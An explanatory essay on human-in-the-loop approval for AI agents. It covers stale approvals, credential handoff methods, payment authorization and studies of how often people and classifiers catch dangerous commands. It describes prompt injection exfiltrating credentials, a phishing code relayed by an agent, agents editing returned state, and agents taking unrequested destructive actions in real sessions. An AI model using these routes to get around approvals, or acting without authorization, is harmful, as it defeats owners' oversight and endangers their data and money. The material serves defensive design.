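Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) version dated July 28, 2026, a tool's server could send its own request to the agent's software in the middle of a job. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead replies that it needs input, which ends the exchange. The agent's software collects the answer and repeats the original request, attaching the answer and a block of state that only the server can interpret. The server doesn't have to store anything between requests, so a different machine can handle the second one.

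The drawback is that the server doesn't control the machine that holds the state during the wait. A compromised agent could try to edit the state, for example by changing db-1 to another server. The specification therefore tells servers to treat returned state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects what anyone is authorized to do, the server must seal it cryptographically and reject it if the seal fails verification. Servers should also include the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the original request (a fingerprint that changes if the request does). MCP's Python toolkit checks all three when the state comes back. A short expiry works when the owner is at a screen, but if they answer hours later, the request may have expired and the server will have to send it again.

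An A2A task carries more of its own record. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it as a unit of work with an identifier, a state, a history and any output. The input-required state shows only that the task is waiting for input, so the software on the user's side has to find someone to ask. AG2's *Advanced*, the guide to one toolkit that supports A2A, describes how the user's agent asks a local person the remote agent's question and continues the same turn with the reply.

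The auth-required state applies when an agent lacks the authority it needs, including further credentials. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A's specification deliberately leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in highlighting this gap because it offers an identity system to fill it, but the gap matters for the shop. If the owner's agent had passed the migration to a specialist agent, the owner's approval might cover db-1, both old servers or the whole account, depending on how the two systems were configured.

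The Agents SDK has a smaller version of this problem. A person who approves a call can choose to keep approving the same tool for the rest of the run, and the SDK saves that choice with the paused state. But the choice applies to every target the tool is used on. An owner who clicked "always approve" for db-1 would also have approved deleting the leftover server with years of orders on it, if the agent tried to do so later in the run. For agents that operate a screen, a single approval can also cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. This is convenient, but the person needs to know what the click will do.

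### Why a question needs a different type from a permission

A user may have to answer two messages from an agent on the same evening, one asking which server is the old one and another asking for permission to delete it. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for personal agents that treats clarifying questions and permission requests as separate types. A component called PermissionBridge sends both to the user, either as Telegram messages with buttons or through a web page.

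For a permission request, the bridge holds a specific call, with the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's reason for making it. The user can approve, deny or modify the call. For a question, the agent receives the user's answer as if a tool had returned it, and uses it in its next round of reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues state that permission requests and questions follow the same protocol and differ only in how the user sees them. Pausing, identification and routing can work the same way for both, but only a yes to a permission request should release a stored command. Without a label for the message type, a harness could mistake the answer "db-1" to a question for consent to delete that server. LangGraph's `interrupt` accepts any value, so the developer has to distinguish the two.

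MCP's forms are well suited to questions. They allow only simple fields, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices, and the owner could use a list to pick one of two servers. The person must be able to review and change the answers before sending them. MCP servers may not use a form to ask for passwords or payment details, which take a separate route. However, an MCP server can suggest default answers, which the agent's software should fill in if it supports defaults, so a hurried owner might submit the suggested answer about which server is old without checking it.

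If the owner uses SemaClaw's "modify" option to change db-1 to another server and then presses approve, the approval covers the edited action. It does not cover the same change if the agent makes it after the owner has approved. For workflows in which an outside system handles approvals, LangChain advises developers to submit a changed request as a new job rather than use the approval response to rewrite the original.

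### Stale approvals

The evening's orders are an example of a stale approval, which someone gave under conditions that no longer hold. Developers have three partial remedies.

The simplest approach is to bind the approval to the exact action and target. For the shop, that means identifying the server by the provider's permanent identifier, since people can reassign a name like db-1 and "the old server" may describe a different machine after the switch. When an agent writes a script, it also helps to ask for approval close to the action. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes an option to approve a call just before the model's code invokes a tool, so the person decides on the call itself and not only the script containing it.

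Binding wouldn't save the new orders, because at 02:00 the agent would delete exactly the server the owner had named. An expiry wouldn't save them either. It limits how much can change before the action runs, but any expiry late enough to permit a deletion at 02:00 also leaves eight hours for orders to come in. Expiries are more useful for approvals that nobody uses promptly, such as one for a task the owner has abandoned.

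A fresh check of the server's state would reveal the orders. LangChain tells developers to re-read external facts such as prices, inventory and policies after a long pause and before changing anything. Deciding what to compare is harder. The check should test the owner's reason for approving the deletion, which was that the new server had a complete copy. New orders are then fine as long as they exist on both servers. A rule that nothing may have changed since 18:00 would fail every night, because a working shop's database changes every few minutes, and the owner would soon be approving the same deletion repeatedly.

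### Performing the action twice

A saved run can also repeat work. When a person answers an interrupt in LangGraph, the library restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. If the step rents a larger server and then asks the owner to confirm the move, it will rent a second server when the owner answers.

LangChain recommends placing such actions after the interrupt or in a separate step. Any action that must run before the interrupt should be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a server by its identifier is close to idempotent because a second attempt finds nothing to delete, but deleting the oldest server is not, because a second attempt deletes the next oldest.

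Restarting a step can also mix up answers. If one step asks several questions, LangGraph matches answers to questions only by their order. Suppose a step asks whether to email customers about a short closure and then whether to delete the server db-1, and a setting can turn off the email question. The owner says yes to the email, but someone turns off that question before the step restarts. The deletion question now comes first, so LangGraph gives it the stored yes, and the agent deletes db-1 without asking the owner. LangChain therefore warns developers not to skip or reorder questions within a step. When parallel branches pause at once, it advises pairing each answer with its question's identifier.

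Failures after approval can also cause repeats. The agent may send the delete command and lose its connection before the provider confirms. Retrying automatically would send the command again, but refusing to retry may leave the job undone. If the harness marks the request "started" before running it, as in the pseudocode, it can later tell that the outcome is uncertain and check with the provider whether the server still exists. Two copies of the harness must not be able to set the mark at the same time. MCP's sealed state doesn't prevent repeats, because a valid seal can be presented twice. MCP requires servers to enforce single use themselves wherever it matters.

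### The wrong person, and requests from subagents

PermissionBridge gives every request a unique identifier, so each answer returns to the agent that asked for it, even when several agents are waiting. But the identifier does not show whether the person who answered had the authority to decide. In a larger business, a web designer might start the agent, receive its request and approve deleting a database that belongs to the finance team.

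MCP servers must tie each question to a user's identity, taken where possible from a verified login rather than from what the agent reports. This prevents one user from answering for another, but it doesn't stop the web designer from approving a database request without the authority to do so. The harness should therefore send each request to the person responsible for its target, in this case the database, and check that person's identity again when the answer arrives. If a company already has an approval system, LangChain advises treating an answer in the agent's window only as a sign that someone has returned. The agent then looks up the decision in the company's system and waits again if it is still pending.

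Subagents, which a main agent starts to handle part of a job, make it harder for even the right person to judge a request. Suppose the shop's agent tells a subagent to remove unused storage, and the owner receives the message "Delete volume 7?" The subagent has found only that nothing is attached to the volume. Its message leaves out that the volume came from the leftover server and may hold the only copy of old orders, because only the main agent has that information.

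In the OpenAI SDK, a subagent's request appears on the main run, where it is less likely to be missed, and the developer resumes the whole run from there. The SDK also separates approval to start a subagent from approval for the tools it uses. A draft of AG-UI, a protocol between agents and user interfaces, gives each interrupt an identifier and a field for the tool call that needs approval. The interrupt can optionally include the identifier of the subagent's run. These identifiers let software trace a request to its origin, but they don't help the owner understand it. The main agent has to add what the subagent didn't know, including the owner's original instruction and where the volume came from.

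### When nobody answers

LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer. The deletion doesn't run while it waits, but someone may find the request and approve it weeks later. SemaClaw keeps the agent's session alive with a timeout that restarts whenever the user interacts with the agent. This helps prevent the session from closing before a slow reader answers, but chatting with the agent about something else also restarts the timeout, so each request still needs its own expiry.

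A system has to distinguish a refusal from a missing answer. In MCP, "decline" means the user explicitly said no, and "cancel" means the user dismissed the form without choosing, for example by closing the window. A cancel can also mean the browser failed to load. The server might respond to a decline by offering an alternative, and to a cancel by asking again later. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, requires agents to treat any answer they don't recognize as a cancel, so a garbled message can't be taken as approval.

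For most destructive actions, the safe default when nobody replies is to do nothing, but this can be a poor default halfway through a job. If the agent has closed the shop to new orders and then stops to ask a question, waiting until morning costs the owner a night's sales. Before it pauses, the agent should have a way to restore a working state, which the harness can use if the request expires. For urgent requests, the owner can also name a second person with authority to answer.

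### The deletion at 02:00

When the deletion comes due, the harness loads the request and confirms that the owner approved it, the approval hasn't expired and the identifier still belongs to db-1. Then it compares the two databases. The new server has none of the orders placed since 17:30, so the condition fails and the harness holds the deletion.

The agent doesn't need to wake the owner yet, because copying the missing orders is part of moving the database. But another customer may order while the copy is running, or in the seconds between a successful comparison and the deletion. To close that gap, the agent has to stop new orders briefly before it checks:

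1. Put the website into maintenance mode, so that nothing writes to db-1.
2. Copy the orders placed since 17:30.
3. Compare the two databases again.
4. Connect the website to the new server, reopen the shop and confirm that new orders arrive there.
5. Delete db-1, using the call the owner approved.

The approval from 18:00 can still cover the last step, since the action and target are the same and the new server now has everything that was on db-1. It covers the maintenance pause only if the original request mentioned it, because an owner running a midnight sale might well have refused. If the copy or the comparison fails, the agent reconnects the website to db-1, reopens the shop and leaves both servers running. The owner then pays for an extra server overnight and finds a new request in the morning.

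## Logins, second factors and payments

At 02:00 the harness may have a valid approval to delete db-1 but be unable to do so because the owner's login at the cloud provider has expired. The provider responds to every command with a login page. The owner could approve the deletion with a yes, but logging in requires something the provider can check, such as a password, a code from a phone or a fingerprint.

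A password works for anyone who has it and for everything the account allows, unlike a yes to "delete db-1", which is of no use to anyone else. If the owner pastes the password into the conversation, it reaches the model and may also end up in logs and in the saved record of a paused run. A prompt injection could then get the agent to send it somewhere. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025), an announcement from the password-manager company 1Password, describes users handing credentials to browser agents anyway so that the agents don't stall mid-task.

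Developers therefore try to complete the login without giving the model the secret. The login method determines what the agent's software holds afterwards. When someone logs in through a browser, the website stores a session cookie in it. The browser sends this string with every later request so that the person doesn't have to log in again. Programs that use a service without a browser usually hold an access token instead. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The service may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking the person again.

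| Method | Where the person's secret goes | What the agent's side receives | Scope and lifetime | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser takeover | Through the agent's browser to the website | A session cookie | Usually the whole account, until the website ends the session | Log out or clear the cookie |
| Password-manager filling | From the manager through the agent's browser to the website | A session cookie | The same as for a takeover | Log out or clear the cookie; blocking the manager stops only future logins |
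| OAuth device flow | From the owner's own browser to the provider | An access token, perhaps a refresh token | What the owner approved; the provider sets the lifetime | Withdraw the program's access at the provider |
| Backchannel authentication | From the owner's phone to the provider | Tokens, perhaps including a refresh token | What the owner approved; the provider sets the lifetime | Withdraw the program's access at the provider |
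| URL mode in MCP | From the owner's browser to the service or the tool's server | Nothing; the tool's server keeps the key or token | What the owner approved for that server | Withdraw the server's access at the service |
| Step-up authentication | From the owner's browser to the provider | A new access token, based on a stronger or more recent login | Often short, for one kind of operation | Let it expire or withdraw it |

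### Taking over the agent's browser

The most direct method is to let the owner briefly use the agent's browser. Cloudflare rents out browsers that run on its servers, and a script controlling one of them can hand control to the owner at a login page. The script requests a link to a live view of the page and sends it to the owner, for example by Slack or email. It then issues a handoff command with instructions such as "Please log in" and waits. The owner opens the link, types the password and the code, and selects "Done" or "Failed". The script receives the result and continues in the browser, which is now logged in.

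The link lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. The handoff has a separate time limit of up to 30 minutes, or no limit if the developer doesn't set one. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link expires after five minutes but the handoff waits for ten, so an owner who checks the phone after seven minutes can't use the link even though the agent is still waiting. A longer-lasting link is also risky, since anyone who gets hold of it could presumably use the page.

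A takeover does not automatically keep the password from the agent, because the script stays connected to the browser while the owner types. Cloudflare also documents a simpler version without the handoff command, in which the script repeatedly reads GitHub's login page to check whether a username has appeared. A script that can read that part of the page can probably read the rest. The harness therefore has to cut off the model's screenshots and page access until the owner has finished.

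Some second factors don't work in a borrowed browser. A passkey, which replaces the password with a key stored on the person's device, often needs the phone to be near the computer that is logging in, and the agent's computer is in a data center. A code sent by text message works, but an agent with access to the messages or inbox where codes arrive could complete the second factor without the owner. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT Work and Codex read text messages on a Mac.

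### Letting a password manager fill the login

With 1Password's Secure Agentic Autofill, no one has to type the login. When the agent reaches a login page, it tells 1Password it needs a login. 1Password finds the matching one and asks the owner to approve it. If the owner has two accounts on the site, 1Password also asks which one to use. Once the owner approves, 1Password sends the login over an encrypted channel from the owner's device to a copy of its extension in the agent's browser, which fills in the form. According to Wang, the password never reaches the model. This description comes from the company itself, and the product entered early access in October 2025 with one partner, the browser platform Browserbase.

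For the owner, the credential prompt is again something like an approval request, answered with one tap. This is faster, but it also encourages the same habit of tapping yes. Password managers normally offer a login only on the site where the person saved it, which gives some protection against fake login pages that a hurried owner might miss.

Wang presents the design as least privilege, meaning that the agent gets no more access than its task requires, but this is true only of the passwords. The agent can't browse the owner's vault. Once it logs in, however, the cloud provider gives its browser the same cookie the owner would get, which allows it to delete either server. Refusing the next request in 1Password wouldn't end that session.

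### Authorizing on a separate device or page

The owner can also log in on their own phone or computer and have the provider issue a token to the agent. The password then never passes through the agent's browser, and passkeys work normally.

Denniss, Bradley and colleagues (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant*, specified such a method for smart TVs and printers, on which typing a password is awkward. For the shop's agent, this "device flow" would go as follows:

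1. The agent's software asks the cloud provider for access and names the scope it wants.
2. The provider returns a long code, which the software keeps, and a short one such as WDJB-MJHT, along with a web address for the owner.
3. The owner opens the address on a phone, logs in, enters the short code, and approves or denies the request.
4. Meanwhile the software asks the provider every five seconds whether the owner has finished. After an approval, the provider replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

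In the standard's example, the codes expire after 30 minutes, so a request made at 02:00 would expire at 02:30. The software should then wait for the user before it starts again.

The short code also needs protection from guessing. A stranger who guessed it could approve the request from their own account. The agent would then have access to the stranger's account and might copy the shop's customer database into it. There are 20⁸, or about 25.6 billion, possible eight-letter codes from a 20-letter alphabet. Denniss and colleagues calculate that the provider should permit only five guesses to keep the odds of a correct guess at around one in several billion.

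Phishing is a more likely problem. An attacker can start the device flow on their own machine, receive a short code and plant it in a file on one of the shop's servers, with a note that the owner must enter it to continue the migration. If the agent passes this on, the owner logs in on the provider's genuine page and gives the attacker a token, even though the password stays secret and the second factor works. Denniss and colleagues recommend that the provider ask whether the device is in the user's possession. This question is useful when the device is a television, but not when it is a cloud agent's machine, which is never in the owner's possession. It would help if the harness displayed these codes itself and the owner ignored any code that arrived in the model's text.

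Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) has no code for an attacker to plant. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies that the software identifies itself to the provider and states which user it needs. The provider then contacts that user on a separate device, often a smartphone. The paper's examples include a bank teller verifying a customer and a shopper authorizing a payment at a terminal, where the user doesn't control the machine making the request. The situation is much the same with a remote agent. After the user approves, the software collects the tokens or the provider delivers them. The provider can also tie a token to the software's cryptographic certificate, so a thief who copies the token can't use it elsewhere.

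A request can carry a short "binding message" for the owner to read. In an example from Ping Identity, which sells login systems, the message summarizes a bank transfer, and the bank's application gets its tokens only after the customer approves. The sample request in Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* has the message "2X56" and expires after 90 seconds. A code like this lets the owner check that their phone and another screen show the same request, but it doesn't describe what the agent will do.

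A clear approval message doesn't limit what the agent's token permits, because the provider enforces the token's scope. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* includes sample code that sets the message and the scope separately. If the message reads "Delete db-1" and the scope is "manage servers", the owner approves one deletion and the agent receives a token that permits others. The harness should therefore derive both from the same stored command. Auth0 claims that with this method, even a compromised agent can't carry out a sensitive action without explicit approval. That is true only if the remote system requires the new token and the agent has no other access, such as a browser with an open session.

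CIBA also makes it easy to send people requests they aren't expecting. An owner who gets a login prompt during dinner may approve it just to clear the screen. The provider can partly guard against this by refusing to contact the phone until the software supplies a code from the user, but an agent that works at night would need to be given that code in advance.

#### URL mode in the Model Context Protocol

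The Model Context Protocol has had a separate URL mode for passwords, keys and payment details since its November 2025 version. The tool's server replies with a web address and a reason for opening it. The agent's software displays the domain and opens the page once the owner consents, without loading any of it beforehand. The owner either types a key into the server's page or logs in at the cloud provider through OAuth. The server stores the key or token under the owner's identity and uses it when the agent repeats its tool call.

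The server must never send this cloud account credential to the agent's software, so someone who stole the agent's entire memory would not find it there. But the agent can still ask the server to use the credential. If the server offers a tool for deleting cloud servers and the owner approved broad access, the agent can delete both cloud servers.

An "accept" in URL mode means only that the owner agreed to open the page. The owner may then close it or forget the password. When the agent's software retries the original request, the server checks whether the login succeeded. A harness that treated "accept" as a completed login would resume the agent too early.

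The server must also check that the person who completes the login is the one whose agent asked for it. Otherwise an attacker could start a connection and send the link to the shop's owner. The owner would log in at the real cloud provider, and the server would attach the owner's cloud account to the attacker's profile.

An agent that controls a browser or a whole screen could also see what its owner types. The Agent Client Protocol, which has adopted URL mode, therefore requires the page to open where the language model can't inspect the page or what the owner enters.

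### Step-up authentication for one sensitive operation

A login at 16:40 may be good enough for listing servers and too old for deleting one. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, also known as RFC 9470, define how a service can demand more in the middle of a session. When the agent sends the delete command with its ordinary token, the provider refuses and could reply like this:

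```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  max_age="300", scope="delete:db-1"
```

`max_age` requires the owner to have actively logged in within the last 300 seconds. Another field, `acr_values`, can require a particular kind of login, such as one with a hardware key. The agent's software sends the owner to the provider's login page with these requirements, receives a new token and repeats the command. If the owner can't meet the requirements, the provider should return an error, because a token that still fell short would make the software send the owner back to log in again.

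The provider decides when to ask, so the check works even if the harness has a bug or a prompt injection has taken over the agent. The decision can also depend on the details of a request. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of an online shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain price.

Bertocci and Campbell's sample token has the scope "purchase" and expires after 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. It also records when the user logged in, which doesn't change when the software renews the token. A refresh token can therefore keep an agent's ordinary access going for weeks but can't make an old login look recent. They note that software may do better to keep its old token for routine work and use the new one only where necessary. If the agent used a short-lived, high-security token for everything, the owner would have to log in again every time it expired.

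How quickly a withdrawn token stops working depends on how the service checks it. Some services check each token with the login server, which reports whether it is still active. Others check only the token's signature and expiry date, so a 47-minute token that the owner withdraws after five minutes may keep working for the remaining 42.

Step-up shows that the owner logged in recently, but not that they agreed to a particular action. The sample token would permit several purchases in those 47 minutes. The shop would need a scope for the deletion as narrow as the one in the example reply, and the standard lets each provider decide whether to offer one.

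### The signed-in browser in ChatGPT Work

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for delegating longer tasks, includes a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that this browser did not accept credentials or sign in to any site, and that a task stopped if a site required a login. An earlier product, ChatGPT agent, let users log in through a special browser view, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*.

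On August 25, 2026, OpenAI added login support to ChatGPT's cloud browser for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), when ChatGPT reaches a login screen, it shows the screen to the user, who enters the credentials and perhaps a security code, and ChatGPT then continues the task. Users can also use a password manager. OpenAI states that the model never receives the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The tasks OpenAI suggests include booking an appointment at the motor vehicle office and checking the cost of an X-ray through an insurer's portal.

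In a later version of the help page, OpenAI adds that a second model checks each login request for signs of phishing before the user sees it. The user can look at the site's address, a preview of the form and the live page. The credentials then go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI's safeguards for the password itself look fairly thorough, if they work as the company describes.

The session lasts longer than the task. According to the release notes, it may stay open for future tasks, and according to the help page, the login persists until it expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie gives access to the account without the password or the second factor, and that it is now stored on a computer at OpenAI that keeps running when the user's laptop is off.

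Suppose the owner logs in to an electricity company's website on Monday so that ChatGPT can compare tariffs. On Friday, the owner asks it to find an old invoice, and it doesn't need a new login, which is the convenience OpenAI intended. But the owner logged in with tariffs in mind, and the agent can now also read years of bills and open the form for changing the bank details. It will still have this access if a prompt injection reaches it during an unrelated task the following week.

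OpenAI keeps two other checks. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website, though the user can let it decide or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. It is also supposed to ask before consequential actions such as bookings and payments, even on a site the user has allowed. OpenAI runs both checks, so the electricity company can't enforce them. Reading private information may not count as a consequential action, so ChatGPT could follow an injected instruction to look something up without first asking the user.

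The user can end the agent's access by clearing the data for one site or all sites in the cloud browser's settings. This signs the agent out, and the next task needs a new login. Some websites also list a customer's active sessions and can end them from their side, which is safer if someone may have copied the cookie.

Other products skip the credential prompt by reusing existing sessions. Anthropic's built-in browser in the Claude desktop app offers to import cookies from the user's ordinary browser. The user can choose which sites to include, but all are selected by default. Someone who accepts the defaults may import logged-in sessions for a bank, an inbox and a cloud account at once, without typing a password. ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps separate logins, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, but ChatGPT may suggest a Chrome extension that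 can use the person's existing ones.

### Payments

The larger server costs money, so the owner needs to have agreed to pay this amount to this company. Step-up authentication doesn't establish that agreement, because a fresh login proves only that the owner was there.

European law already requires that link. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements the EU's second Payment Services Directive and has applied since September 2019, payment providers must normally require strong authentication for an online payment. This means at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes after the payer approves, the code becomes invalid. Payment companies call this dynamic linking.

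Suppose the owner authorizes a €400 payment to the cloud provider for a year's hosting. If the agent picks a plan that costs €430, or a malicious page swaps in another seller, the bank should reject the payment. The owner then gets a second prompt, which is the only protection against a swapped seller.

Exemptions from strong authentication determine how much an agent can spend in Europe without a person. A provider may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the payments made without it total €100 or there have been five in a row. It may also skip it for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for payees on a list that the payer has approved. The regulation predates AI agents and has no special category for them. In November 2025, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new regulation that would replace much of the directive but keep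 strong authentication.

In the United States, OpenAI has built a comparable approval step into ChatGPT Wallet. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, announced the feature on November 13, 2026, for adult Pro subscribers with an eligible US card. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent pays with a substitute credential, so neither it nor the merchant receives the real card number. This request is better than "Allow purchase?" because it includes the facts the user needs. Whether the payment would fail if the total changed depends on how tightly the substitute credential is tied to the approved purchase. OpenAI warns that an approval doesn't confirm the order, so the agent still has to check that the merchant accepted it.

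Both of these need a person at the moment of payment. Signed spending mandates are meant to let the person agree in advance. Google published the best-known scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with backing from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. In that first version, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for particular goods at a particular price. A user who expects to be away signs an "intent mandate", which sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent buys when it finds something that meets them. The signatures are cryptographic, so a merchant or bank can check later what the user agreed to and whether anyone altered the mandate.

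A mandate therefore settles some disputes about whether the owner authorized a purchase, but it doesn't ensure that the purchase is a good one. If the owner signs a mandate for "a larger database server, up to €500", an agent that buys an unsuitable server for €499 has stayed within it.

Mandates are an industry specification, and signing one doesn't release a European bank from its legal duties. A cart mandate specifies the amount and the payee, so it could fit with dynamic linking fairly easily. An intent mandate for "up to €500 from any reputable host" doesn't specify an exact amount or a payee, so unless an exemption applies, the bank would apparently still have to contact the owner once the agent had chosen. That would remove most of the benefit of signing in advance.

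### The database move with a lasting session and with one-hour tokens

Suppose the owner's agent first needs access to the cloud account at 16:40. It rents the larger server, finishes copying the database at 17:30 and comes back at 02:00 to copy the remaining orders, switch the website over and delete db-1. Over the next month it runs four weekly backup checks, each taking less than an hour.

With a broad session, the owner logs in through the agent's browser, and the provider's cookie lasts 30 days. With narrow tokens, the owner authorizes each piece of work on a phone. Each token lasts an hour, comes without a refresh token, and covers only named servers and operations. A password and its second factor count as one prompt.

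| | 30-day session | One-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Credential prompts for the move | 1, at 16:40 | 2, at 16:40 and 02:00 |
| Credential prompts for the month | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Time the agent has access | 30 × 24 = 720 hours | At most 6 hours |
| Rent more servers | At any time | From 16:40 to 17:40 |
| Delete db-1 | At any time | From 02:00 to 03:00 |
| Delete the leftover server with the old orders | At any time | Never |
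| Delete the backups | At any time | Never |
| Create new users or access keys | At any time | Never |

With five fewer prompts, the account stays open 120 times as long. The last row may matter most, because an access key that the agent creates on the first day can outlive the session. An owner who later clears the cookie would think the access had ended, but the key would still work.

The harness sends its approval request for the deletion in both cases. Under the broad session, that request is the only safeguard against the agent deleting the leftover server. Under the narrow tokens, the provider would reject the command even if the harness allowed it. The harness still has to check for missing orders, though, because the second token permits deleting db-1.

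One drawback of the narrow tokens is that the prompt at 02:00 wakes the owner. The owner can't approve the access in advance at 18:00, because a one-hour token would expire at 19:00. After being woken, the owner will probably choose the 30-day session next time. A refresh token would avoid the prompt, but the agent could then renew its "one-hour" access all month.

A better solution is to authorize the less dangerous work for longer. At 16:40 the owner could authorize a twelve-hour token that lets the agent rent one server, copy data and switch the website, but not delete anything. The agent finishes the switch at night and leaves db-1 running. At 08:00 the owner answers a step-up prompt for deleting db-1. The move still takes two prompts, and the shop pays for six more hours of the old server.

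## How well people judge approval requests

When the owner answers the provider's prompt at 08:00, the provider can check who is approving the deletion of db-1. It can't check whether the owner read the request, or whether someone who read it would notice a mistake. The chance of catching a mistake depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or model, refuses.

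### One dangerous command in a routine session

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

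The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 143 − 6 = 137 | 6 | 143 |
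| Person approved | 800 | 116 − 6 = 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 1,053 − 937 = 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2% (six commands) of those it allowed. Some commands presumably looked harmless to both, though six cases are too few to say much about which ones.

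Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness can't be the main problem, because testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers were still answering, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

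The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command that wiped it, whereas the shop's owner could lose years of orders. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about agents' permission requests. Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People guarding their own live systems would therefore probably catch more than 13.6%, though the study can't show how much more.

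The study also tested only one kind of event, a single clearly dangerous command. If an agent picks the wrong one of two servers, its command still looks right. A stranger would probably miss that mistake more often, but an owner who knows the servers might catch it. The classifier also does worse on subtler cases. It missed 17% of the real overreach in Anthropic's earlier test, compared with 11% of the commands in this study.

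Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It did not publish how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in these sessions, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

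### Approval rates for commands and for plans

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't by itself prove that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may well be right. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99.9%, which is more than real users approve.

Two users can also have the same approval rate and very different catch rates:

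| Out of 10,000 requests | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 290 | 299 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both users refuse many harmless requests, which is normal, because people also refuse when an agent does a job clumsily. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. The 13.6% from the planted commands, despite its limits, is therefore better evidence of inattention than the 97%.

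Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single commands. Evidently, they don't habitually approve every kind of request. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without noticing any danger. A plan contains many decisions to disagree with, it usually arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, and rejecting it wastes little work. Anthropic planted no dangerous plans, so it is unknown how often users would catch one.

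A plan for the database move would let the owner make one decision about the whole job instead of forty about copy commands. Reading "copy the database, switch the website, delete db-1", the owner might notice that the plan includes no backup. However, approval of a plan can become outdated like any other approval, so the deletion still needs its own request. According to Wang and colleagues, users of Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, review a plan at the start and the proposed code changes later. In a study by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

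### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyze their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

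Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes, yet the flagged sessions give Anthropic's percentages:

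| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
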